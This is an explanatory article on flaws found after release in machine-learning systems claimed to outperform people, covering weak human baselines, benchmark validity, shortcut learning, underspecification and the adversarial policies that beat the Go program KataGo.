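# Flaws found after release in machine-learning systems said to outperform people

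## Claims of superhuman performance and what counts as a serious flaw

Machine-learning systems acquire a skill from examples or practice rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Since the mid-2010s, developers have announced that one system after another outperforms people at a single task, such as playing the board game Go, reading X-rays, matching photographs of faces or driving a taxi. A superhuman claim is a public statement of this kind, that a system scores above people, or above experts, on a stated measure. Some of these claims have held up. In other cases, outsiders who tried the finished system found mistakes that a competent person would hardly ever make, and some of those mistakes led to a recall, which is a correction or withdrawal recorded with a regulator.

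A claim must state a measure to be testable. In late 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a conference in Abu Dhabi that AI was now in most cases smarter than the best scientists. He gave no concrete evidence, according to Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*, and named no test that anyone could repeat. Other people can check a claim about the share of photographs that a program mislabels by running the program on photographs.

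Claims that can fail such a check raise three questions: how often serious flaws turn up after release, what leads outside researchers to look for flaws and publish them, and which tests before release would have shown the flaws sooner. Here, "outside researchers" means anyone who tests a system without being employed or directed by its developer.

### How a superhuman claim is made

A developer picks a narrow benchmark, which measures one task using a fixed set of test cases or a rate such as crashes per mile. Somebody obtains a human baseline, which is the score of a group of people on that benchmark. The developer then compares the system's average with the human average, announces the result if the system is ahead, and sometimes releases the system to users.

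In 2015, Microsoft researchers claimed superhuman performance on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A program gets five guesses per picture and makes an error if the right class is not among them. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94%, against 5.1% for people, and had "surpassing human-level performance" in its subtitle. The human figure came from one annotator, who had practised on other ImageNet pictures, worked with 13 sample images beside each class name, and labelled a random 1,500 of the 100,000 test pictures. An error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 pictures is about 76 mistakes, and its standard error is more than half a percentage point, which is larger than the program's lead of 0.16 points.

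He and his colleagues wrote that the result did not show that machine vision is better than human vision in general, and that their program still made mistakes on pictures that people find easy.

### How the choice of people moves the baseline

A year later another Microsoft group claimed parity with people in transcribing telephone conversations, in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016). The group measured word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. To see how professionals do in their ordinary work, they added the test recordings to a commercial vendor's weekly batch without comment. One transcriber typed and a second listened and corrected. On calls between strangers, the professionals had an error rate of 5.9% and the system 5.8%.

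Xiong and colleagues also quote error rates that earlier researchers had found on different recordings, 4.1 to 4.5% for extremely careful transcription and 9.6% for quick transcription. The comparison is loose, but if those rates carried over, the same system's error rate would have been more than one percentage point higher than the careful transcribers' and almost four points lower than the quick ones'. IBM researchers measured the human error rate again the next year and, in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), judged parity "not achieved yet".

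In a more recent case, from medicine, King and Nori announced Microsoft's MAI-DxO in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* in June 2025. In this program, several language-model agents work through a patient's file, ask for details and order tests. It correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 19.9% for 21 generalist doctors. The doctors worked without search engines, colleagues or textbooks, as The Stack pointed out in *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that medical practice today relies on these resources. In the peer-reviewed version, published in *Science* in October 2026, the doctors could look things up. Their score rose to 36.1%, while the system scored 83.2% on 304 cases, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims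 Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

The machine's lead was still large after the baseline nearly doubled. But part of the objection holds. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the comparison left out specialists and medical teams, who usually handle such cases.

Human baselines depend on the participants' effort as well as their expertise. For *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, Collins downloaded the answers from a study in which ChatGPT outscored physicians on the quality and empathy of replies to patients. The physicians' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's averaged 211. Some physicians may well have done better with more time, but the study could not show whether they would have.

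By contrast, the human baseline at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a programming contest in Tokyo, would be hard to make much stronger. In 2025 a Polish programmer, Przemysław Dębiak, narrowly beat OpenAI's entry in one of the contest's two divisions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reported that OpenAI's system won both divisions in 2026. In the second, it solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

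Readers can judge a human baseline only if the developer describes it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, recommends reporting the number of people, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, the conditions they worked under, and any difference between their test and the machine's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with that standard and found noticeable gaps, including missing sample questions. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined academic papers on language technology from 2023 to 2025 that used people to judge machine-written text, and found that many also omitted basic details of how the judging worked.

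### Well-known claims

Entries in the table below can be compared within a row but not between rows. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the same caution about a similar chart. For two of the tests in that chart, nobody measured human performance. The human score was set at 100% because people routinely do the tasks.

| Year | Task and system | Measure | Human baseline | Reported result | Status |
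|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Face matching, several models | Accuracy on pairs of photographs | Crowd workers | Level with people or better | Research models |
| 2015 | ImageNet (He and colleagues) | Error with five guesses | One practised annotator, 1,500 images | 4.94% against 5.1% | Research model |
| 2016 | Go, AlphaGo | Five-game match | Lee Sedol, a leading professional | Won 4–1 | Research system |
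| 2016 | Telephone speech (Xiong and colleagues) | Word error rate | Professional transcribers at routine work | 5.8% against 5.9% | Research system |
| 2017 | Pneumonia on chest X-rays, CheXNet | Score combining missed cases and false alarms | Four radiologists | Above their average | Research model |
| 2018 | Chinese–English news translation, Microsoft | Ratings by bilingual judges | Professional translations | Parity | Research system |
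| 2021 | SuperGLUE language tests, DeBERTa | Average over the tasks | Mostly crowd workers | Above people | Model released publicly |
| 2023 onwards | Robotaxis, Waymo | Injury crashes per mile | Crash rates of human drivers | Fewer crashes | Carries paying passengers |
| 2025, 2026 | Diagnosis from case files, MAI-DxO | Share of correct diagnoses | Generalist doctors, in 2026 with reference works | 85% against 20%; 83.2% against 36.1% | Not yet in general use |
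| 2026 | Emergency diagnosis, OpenAI's o1-preview | Graded diagnoses at three moments of care | Doctors | Matched or beat them | Released model |
| 2026 | Programming, OpenAI | AtCoder finals | 12 finalists | Won both divisions | Contest entry |

The emergency study appeared in *Science* in April 2026. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the study used records of actual patients at a Boston hospital. This makes it closer to practice than tests on published puzzle cases, though it was still a test on records. Microsoft expects major deployments of MAI-DxO in 2027, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026).

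Most of the systems in the table never became products, but Go professionals still learned from AlphaGo. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that human play had improved as players broke with traditional strategies.

### Benchmark scores as evidence for products

Research scores also reach buyers through marketing. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, describe a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community adopts to compare methods. Their complaint concerns construct validity, meaning how well a test represents the ability it is said to measure. An ImageNet score measures performance on ImageNet, and the make-up of the collection gives reasons to doubt that it measures seeing in general. In the 2011 version, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India, and the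 objects tend to sit in the middle of the frame. The makers of GLUE, the forerunner of SuperGLUE, chose its tasks from 30 proposals by colleagues, partly on the basis of licensing and file formats.

Raji and colleagues think the distortion is worst in sales material. Microsoft called DeBERTa's result on SuperGLUE "an important milestone toward general AI" in January 2021. They write that Baidu, the Chinese search company, cheated on ImageNet to support its marketing. They also warn that an average can hide poor results for a minority of users, and so help justify a release that a breakdown by group would have stopped. They ask for tests of concrete tasks with a clear scope, not for an end to benchmarks. By that standard, crashes per mile is a better kind of measure for a taxi than SuperGLUE is for "language understanding", because passengers care about crashes directly.

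### What counts as a serious flaw

Every system in the table makes errors, as people do, so an isolated error does not count as a serious flaw. A serious flaw is a repeatable failure that a competent person would rarely make, or one that led a developer or regulator to require a correction. The second criterion is looser, because a regulator may require a correction for a fault that human drivers share, but a public register shows whether it is met.

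The failures are found in different ways. Some are blunders that an opponent can provoke but that ordinary games against good players might never reveal. For example, researchers have beaten KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, with an adversarial policy, a player trained only to exploit KataGo's mistakes.

Other flaws affect only a slice, or definable part, of the cases. He and colleagues' ImageNet program made no errors in 113 classes but failed on 38% of the pictures of spotlights, some of which its makers thought were easy for people. They found this by listing the error rate for each class, which anyone with the labels can do.

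Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system is tested on and those it handles in use. The telephone transcription system built by Xiong and colleagues had an error rate of 5.8% on calls between strangers and 11.0% on calls between friends and family. If they had tested it only on calls between strangers, a customer who used it for calls between friends and family would have found nearly twice the advertised error rate. Professional transcribers also did worse on those calls (11.3%), so the higher error rate by itself does not count against the system.

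Finally, the comparison between the system and people may have been invalid from the start. This is a flaw in the claim, and the system itself may work well. Correcting it requires testing the people again rather than updating the software.

### Invalid comparisons in language understanding

The SuperGLUE benchmark is the best-documented case. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) reviewed the papers behind its ten tasks. The best systems outscored people on six of the tasks, by up to 7.8 points. On seven of the ten, people had answered only part of the test that the systems took. For one set of yes-or-no questions, the human score was based on 100 of the 3,245 items, about 3%.

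Declerck and colleagues also suspect that low pay depressed the human scores, which is plausible but unproven. Crowd workers on one reading task earned $3.60 an hour. On another, for which no pay rate is on record, people got 18.2% of simple true-or-false judgements wrong. But low pay cannot fully explain the machines' lead, because workers on six of the tasks earned $23.75 an hour and machines outscored them on some of those too.

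The answer key is a clearer problem. One passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it is yes. Unlike a person reading the passage, a program trained on thousands of items from the same source can learn the habits of whoever wrote the key. At a conference in Copenhagen, Declerck and colleagues gave 25 participants six items from a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The majority disagreed with the key on three of them. People still outscored the machines on that task, 80.0 to 77.7, so the key did not create a false win for the machines there, but it probably lowered the human score.

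In an earlier study of GLUE, keeping only the items on which all five annotators agreed shifted the gap between models and people by more than three points on average in people's favour. Newer tests have the same weakness. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases in the dataset behind the 2026 MAI-DxO study and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*.

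Declerck and colleagues concluded only that nobody had shown that language models outperformed people, and that without a fair test nobody could claim the reverse either. Models have improved a great deal since then, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the leading ones outperform PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Because this comparison is with experts, the objection to crowd workers does not apply, but the objection to faulty answer keys still could.

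## Why a system can beat people on average and still fail badly

A benchmark score is an average over many cases, and a good average leaves room for one kind of case on which a system nearly always fails. To see how much room, divide the cases into slices that do not overlap and together cover every case. Let w be a slice's share of the cases and e the error rate on that slice. The overall error rate E is then

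E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

A slice with a small share adds little to E, however high its own error rate.

Suppose people get 5% of cases wrong, whatever the type of case. A system gets 2% wrong on 99% of cases and 60% wrong on the remaining 1%. Its overall error rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 60% = 2.58%, about half the human rate, so the claim that it outperforms people on average would be true. But on that 1% of cases, the system is wrong twelve times as often as people, and those cases account for about 23% of its mistakes.

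The example does not depend on carefully chosen numbers. Even if the system got every case in the small slice wrong, its overall error rate would rise only to 2.98%, still below the doctors' 5%. A larger share of these cases would reverse the ranking. If that share is x, the system's error rate is 2% + 58% × x, which passes 5% when x reaches about 5.2%. A hospital where such patients make up 6% of the cases would do better with its doctors, even though the same system beat doctors elsewhere. This is the simplest form of distribution shift, in which the mix of cases changes while the error rate for each type stays fixed.

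People also do worse on some kinds of cases, so the flat 5% is a simplification. The formula also counts all mistakes as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine or driving.

### What a random test set can miss

People can measure the error rate on a slice of the data they know about, but a slice nobody has thought of gets tested only if examples of it happen to be in the test set.

If a system's failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n randomly drawn cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule, which they credit to Hanley, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If none of n patients has had a complication and n is greater than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval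 for the complication rate is 3/n. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can therefore rule out only rates above 3%. A system with no failures in 1,000 test cases could still fail about once in 333.

A random test must be large to reveal a flaw that affects only a rare type of case. If the type occurs once in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 3,000 random cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the system fails on 60% of cases of this type, the tester needs about 5,000 for the same chance of seeing at least one failure, and a single failure would look like any other mistake. Collecting 50 cases of this type, enough to estimate the failure rate on them to within about 14 percentage points, would take about 50,000 random cases.

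The annotator behind the ImageNet human baseline labelled only one or two pictures per class on average, which is enough for an overall score but far too few to show which classes people label better than the program does.

Statisticians have objected to some uses of the 3/n rule. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a deliberately cautious bound can be counterproductive when someone uses it in a later decision, and that it is better to use all the available information and report the full range of uncertainty. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. For example, if 20 groups of 100 patients each have no complications, the rule gives 3% for every group but 0.15% for all 2,000 patients together. Both objections apply to using 3/n as an estimate of the failure rate.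 The rule can also be used to describe how high the failure rate could still be after a test with no failures. For that purpose it is if anything generous to the developer, since it assumes that the test cases are a random sample of those the system will handle in use.

### When an opponent chooses the cases

An opponent at Go or a person trying to fool a face-recognition gate can choose the cases the system faces, and so does not have to wait for a rare one. The relevant number is then the highest error rate on any slice of cases that the person can find and produce. For the system in the example, this is 60% instead of the average of 2.58%. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between average-case and worst-case performance.

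Game theory has an exact measure of the worst case. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The value of the game, v*, is what a player earns on average when both sides play perfectly. For a fixed player π, the best response b(π) is the opposing strategy that leaves π with the least. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate exploitability*, start from the gap between the two results:

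exploitability of π = v* − v(π, b(π))

where v(π, b(π)) is what π earns against its best response. The gap is zero for a player that no opponent can push below the value of the game, and positive for every other player.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how exploitability differs from average performance. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, the value of the game is 0. A player who picks each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. A player who always picks rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, because an opponent who always picks paper wins every game. But against a crowd that picks scissors 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each, the rock player averages 0.4 per game and the unexploitable player averages 0, so a ranking based on those games would put the more exploitable player first.

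Nobody can compute the exploitability of a Go program exactly. According to Timbers and colleagues, the calculation is barely feasible for one form of two-player poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. They instead freeze the player and train an opponent against it. The trained opponent's winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could win.

Researchers have trained opponents to exploit a system's weaknesses, and checked this method on small games where the exact answer is known. In Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, one trained program lost 0.72 per game to a near-optimal player, but would have lost about 2.4 to a best response, the strategy that wins the most against it. A match against a strong opponent can therefore badly understate a weakness. A match against an opponent trained to exploit the system can understate it too. Against a poker player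 that always calls, the trained opponent won only 69% of the possible winnings, while a simpler method won 99%. A failed search for an exploit is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Exploitability is also a crude measure in games that end in a win or loss. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a player that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find the exploit. That seems right for judging products, since a weakness that takes years of computing to find is less dangerous than one a hobbyist can find in an afternoon.

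### Why self-play need not remove the weakness

Many game programs learn by self-play, which means they improve by playing against copies of themselves. Because each copy exploits the other's mistakes, self-play should remove weaknesses if skill is transitive, meaning that whoever beats B also beats everyone B beats. It may not do so in a non-transitive game, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

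Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program mostly plays rock. A program trained to beat it will mostly play paper, the next will mostly play scissors, and the one after that will mostly play rock again. Each program beats the one before it, but the tenth is as easy to exploit as the first. *ApproxED* (2023), which proposes a method for finding unexploitable strategies, reports that earlier techniques usually cycled like this or diverged.

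In Go, an adversarial policy beats KataGo, KataGo plays better than human professionals, and most amateurs beat the adversarial policy. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to unexploitable play, but real training is not idealised. The cycle also appeared despite a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, that real games such as Go become more transitive as skill increases, so cycles should matter little among the strongest players.

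Self-play removes some weaknesses, but Wang and colleagues expect it to find the easy exploits and miss the harder ones. Many of those are presumably in positions that two copies of the same program rarely reach, so the program gets little practice in them.

### Shortcuts in the data

Programs that classify pictures or text, which do not normally learn by playing an opponent, often fail on certain kinds of input because they have learned shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use.

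"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the positions no longer matched the shapes, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned to use the object's position instead of its shape.

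At least three rules solve the original task: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. People would expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures favours it. Testing on similar pictures cannot reveal which rule the network has learned, since all three give the right answers. The tester has to make the rules give different answers, for instance by moving the objects or changing their size.

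Geirhos and colleagues report the same pattern in larger systems. Networks that recognised cows on grass failed on cows in unexpected places such as beaches, and a pneumonia detector learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Shortcuts like these work as long as the cue matches the correct answer, so the errors collect in the slice of the formula where it doesn't. If only 1% of the cow pictures in a test set show a beach, failures on those pictures will barely lower the score.

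Classifiers can rely on misleading cues even when a reliable rule is easy to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found this in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, where they studied simple classifiers on easy tasks in which success seemed likely. They trace the failures to two kinds of skew in the training data, one geometric and one statistical. Adding more data of the same kind does not reliably fix the problem. Geirhos and colleagues write that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

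Whether a cue counts as a fault depends on where people will use the system. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that researchers often use "spurious correlation" to mean a correlation that fails to hold outside the training data. By that standard, grass is a good cue for a program that only counts cows in a pasture.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

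Sometimes a program can get the top score only by using a shortcut in the data. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions that worry them, so a program trained on their photographs scores best if it uses the ink. Every program trained to the optimum on those photographs would have this defect. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a different problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many programs that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

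Their simplest illustration is an epidemic forecast. It depends on β, the daily rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and forecasters can estimate only this difference from early case counts. The pair β = 0.2, D = 10 and the pair β = 0.6, D = 2 both give growth of about 10% a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But in the standard model, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak under the first pair and about 1.5% under the second. To choose between them, forecasters need information from outside the data, such as how long patients remain infectious.

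D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, then looked for the same effect in large systems. They trained each system several times, changing little or nothing except the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting values. After confirming that the versions scored nearly the same on ordinary tests, they ran stress tests, each designed to probe one particular behaviour.

| Task | Versions | Ordinary test | Stress test | Result |
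|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated photographs | 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Photographs, BiT, a larger network | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Photographs with altered contrast | 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Eye disease from retinal photographs | 10 | Little spread | A type of camera absent from training | Wider spread (p = 0.007) |
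| Skin conditions | 10 | Little spread | Each skin type separately | Spread beyond chance for one type (p = 0.03) |
| Similarity of sentences, BERT | 100 | 0.87 to 0.90 correlation with human ratings | Correlation of gender bias in the scores with the share of women in each job | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Kidney injury from hospital records | 15 | 34.6 to 36.6 on a precision measure | Times of day shifted, some blood tests removed | Lower scores and wider spread |

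Among the photograph programs, the ordinary score barely predicted the score on altered pictures, so a developer with 50 equally good versions could not have used it to pick the one that would do best on altered pictures. In the kidney study, when the researchers shifted the times, two versions that differed only in their random seed each changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients or moments. The skin result is much weaker. D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory, and the suspicious-looking variation for another skin type was consistent with chance.

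The table also shows the limits of this explanation. On pixelated photographs the average score fell by 56 points, while the standard deviation between versions was only 2.4 points. Most of that failure was common to all 50 versions, and no choice of seed would have avoided it. However, D'Amour and colleagues point out that they mostly varied only the seed. Varying other arbitrary choices would probably have revealed larger differences. They aimed to detect underspecification, not to measure its full extent.

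### Later replies

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, asked whether versions that differ only by random seed differ in quality. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart on the test set, but this gap was almost entirely luck, since the top quarter of runs on one half of the test images beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half. For 1,000 programs trained on ImageNet, he estimated a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on the ordinary test and 0.257 points on a set of sketches of the same objects. This supports the central claim of D'Amour and colleagues that versions equal on familiar data can differ on unfamiliar data, although a quarter of a point is small. Jordan writes that the reason for the larger variation on sketches is unknown.

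A more serious challenge came from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which found that accuracy on ordinary data strongly predicted accuracy on shifted data across many models and several kinds of shift. There were exceptions, including some artificial corruptions and a set of tissue images. The two findings are compatible because Miller and colleagues compared models of widely differing quality, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared versions with the same ordinary score. A higher ordinary score can generally predict better accuracy on shifted data, but it can't help choose between models whose ordinary scores are the same.

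Later work has found conditions under which the correlation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data fails. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that when many training labels were wrong and a misleading cue was present, the models that did better on ordinary data did worse on shifted data. The effect disappeared when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that averaging can itself produce the correlation. They searched the shifted data for coherent subsets in which the correlation failed, and found some in widely used benchmarks. In one comparison of chest X-ray models, some of the best at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second hospital, according to MIT EECS's *Why it’s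 critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. Because the researchers searched for subsets where the correlation fails, their results show that such subsets can be large, but not how often an unselected group of patients would show the same failure.

### What theory cannot give

The slice formula limits how much of the data can have a high error rate. If the overall error rate is E, slices with an error rate of at least e can make up no more than E/e of the cases. For the system with an overall rate of 2.58%, slices with an error rate of 60% or more can cover at most 4.3% of the cases. They could also cover none, since a system with a 2.58% error rate on every slice would have the same overall score.

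Counting bad slices also requires a rule for what qualifies as one, because anyone can gather a system's mistakes afterwards, call them a slice and report an error rate of 100%. A slice is informative only if someone can describe it without looking at the mistakes and the system then fails on new cases that fit the description.

Wang and colleagues assume that every Go program has weak spots, because no computer can play perfectly, but this does not show how hard those weak spots are to find. For other tasks, experiments show that flaws are possible, but the way researchers choose tests makes the results a poor guide to how common flaws are. Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests on which most current models struggle. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in every application they examined, but for photographs they used tests already known to expose fragile models. Estimating how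 common serious flaws are would require choosing systems without regard to their known failures and searching each one in a comparable way.

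## Experiments that attacked superhuman Go programs

In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained attacking programs, called adversarial policies, that beat the Go program KataGo. KataGo's developer changed its training in response, and the researchers then found ways to beat the changed versions too.

Two Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group. When the opponent fills the last empty point touching a group, the whole group comes off the board. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board then wins.

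### KataGo and its search

David Wu released KataGo as open-source software in 2019, and many players use it to practise against and to analyse their games. It learns by playing against itself. From a board position, its neural network estimates the chance of winning and assigns a probability to each possible next move. Wang and colleagues put KataGo's level at about that of a top-100 European player when it uses only these outputs and doesn't look ahead.

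Normally KataGo also searches. It builds a tree of possible continuations from the current board, adding one position at a time, and each addition is called a visit. To decide where to look next at its own turns, it picks the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimated result over the positions already examined after c, and π(c) is the probability that the network gives to c. S is the number of positions examined so far from the current point in the tree, S(c) is the number of those that follow c, and α is a constant. The second term shrinks as the search examines more positions after c, so the search returns to moves it has examined less. At the opponent's turns, the search follows the moves that look worst for KataGo. When the search reaches its limit on positions, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

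Wang and colleagues attacked a June 2022 network that they estimated was much stronger than the best human players when it used 4,096 visits per move. At ten million visits, each move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

### How the attacker learned

Like any player, the attacker could only place a stone or pass. During training, it could also run KataGo's network on any board position and read the outputs, but it could not access the weights, the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access.

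In self-play, a program learns from the moves of both sides. Wang and colleagues instead trained their attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the attacker's moves. Training on KataGo's moves as well would have taught the attacker to imitate KataGo.

The researchers also changed the attacker's search to better predict the moves KataGo would really play, including blunders. Ordinary search models the opponent as choosing moves the same way the searcher does. The modified search instead drew KataGo's moves in the tree from KataGo's own network, which modelled KataGo as if it never looked ahead. A more exact version ran KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the tree, but this multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

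The attacker's network was small and started with random weights, so at first it lost almost every game to a strong opponent. It could still learn from lost games because its training included side tasks such as predicting which player would end up owning each point. Wang and colleagues also started it against weak opponents, using early networks from KataGo's public archive, which covers its whole training history. Whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, they moved it to a later network or gave the victim more search.

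### The pass attack and the scoring rule

The first successful attacking program won 99.9% of its games against the June 2022 network when the network played without search. Training the program took 20.4 days on one V100 data-centre graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train the network.

One attacker takes a small corner and scatters a few hopeless stones through the large area that KataGo controls. KataGo passes, the attacker passes too, and the game ends. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which computers use because scoring with them requires no judgement, an area counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones. The attacker scores its corner, while KataGo scores nothing for the area with the stray stones in it.

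Go players objected that KataGo had lost on a technicality. In a club game, the players would agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them before counting, and KataGo would win. KataGo may have learned to stop playing where a person would.

Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off the optional features that make KataGo follow human custom. The network receives the rules in force as an input, and the rules under which KataGo lost, with small variations, made up a larger share of its training than any others. Wang added in an online discussion that KataGo can recognise that passing loses, but that with very little search it does not look far enough ahead to avoid the mistake.

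The reply answers the objection that the researchers had made KataGo play a game it was never meant to play. But the pass attack is still weak evidence about KataGo as people use it, because a little search removes most of the problem. Against a victim with only eight visits, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%. It recovered to 88% only when the attacker used the more computationally demanding search that models the victim exactly.

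Wang and colleagues then wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, which was about as strong as before in ordinary play. However, the patch also stopped KataGo from passing in some standoffs where passing is the right move because whoever moves first loses stones. Another attacker learned to set up such standoffs, and it consistently beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original.

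### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program and got an attacker that wins without relying on the scoring rule. It begins by placing a small group of stones. KataGo's stones form a ring around the group, and the attacker gradually encloses the ring from outside. The ring now has enemy stones on both sides and is running out of empty points.

KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which has few empty points of its own. An amateur would see this, but KataGo plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the last empty point and takes the whole ring off the board. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In six sample games on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, the attacker beat the patched program without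 search by 106 to 137 points on a 361-point board.

Search helped KataGo much less here than against the pass attack:

| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | None | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The 72% win rate comes from 36 wins in 50 games, so the true rate could be between about 58% and 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable for an attacker that loses to amateurs. The attacker used only 600 visits per move, and more visits did not improve its results.

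This attack used far more compute than the first. It took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on one V100, which Wang and colleagues estimated at just under 14% of the compute used to train the victim. A later estimate of KataGo's training compute lowers the share to about 10%.

### People who used the attack

The attacker's games were clear enough for people to learn from. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied them and then played on KGS, a public Go server, without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, with both searching at 100,000 visits per move.

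An online post was titled for its conclusion, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A commenter objected that people were carrying out a strategy that a KataGo-style program had found for them with a great deal of computing. That is how the weakness was found, but people who know the strategy can use it without that computing. KataGo still outplays everyone who plays ordinary Go against it, so it is superhuman by that measure, but not if "superhuman" means that no person can reliably win.

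The trained attacker did poorly against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People using the same idea adapted better and have beaten both programs, as well as Sai and Tencent's FineArt. Somebody could therefore find a weakness in an open program and try it by hand on a closed one whose network they cannot run.

### Seeding KataGo's training with cyclic positions

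From mid-December 2022, 0.08% of the self-play games in KataGo's training run started from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Wu later added more positions as players found them, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

Improved networks resisted the attack at first. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games without any search, and in all 50 games with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved networks. The attacker began winning again, still by capturing a ring of stones. It won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000.

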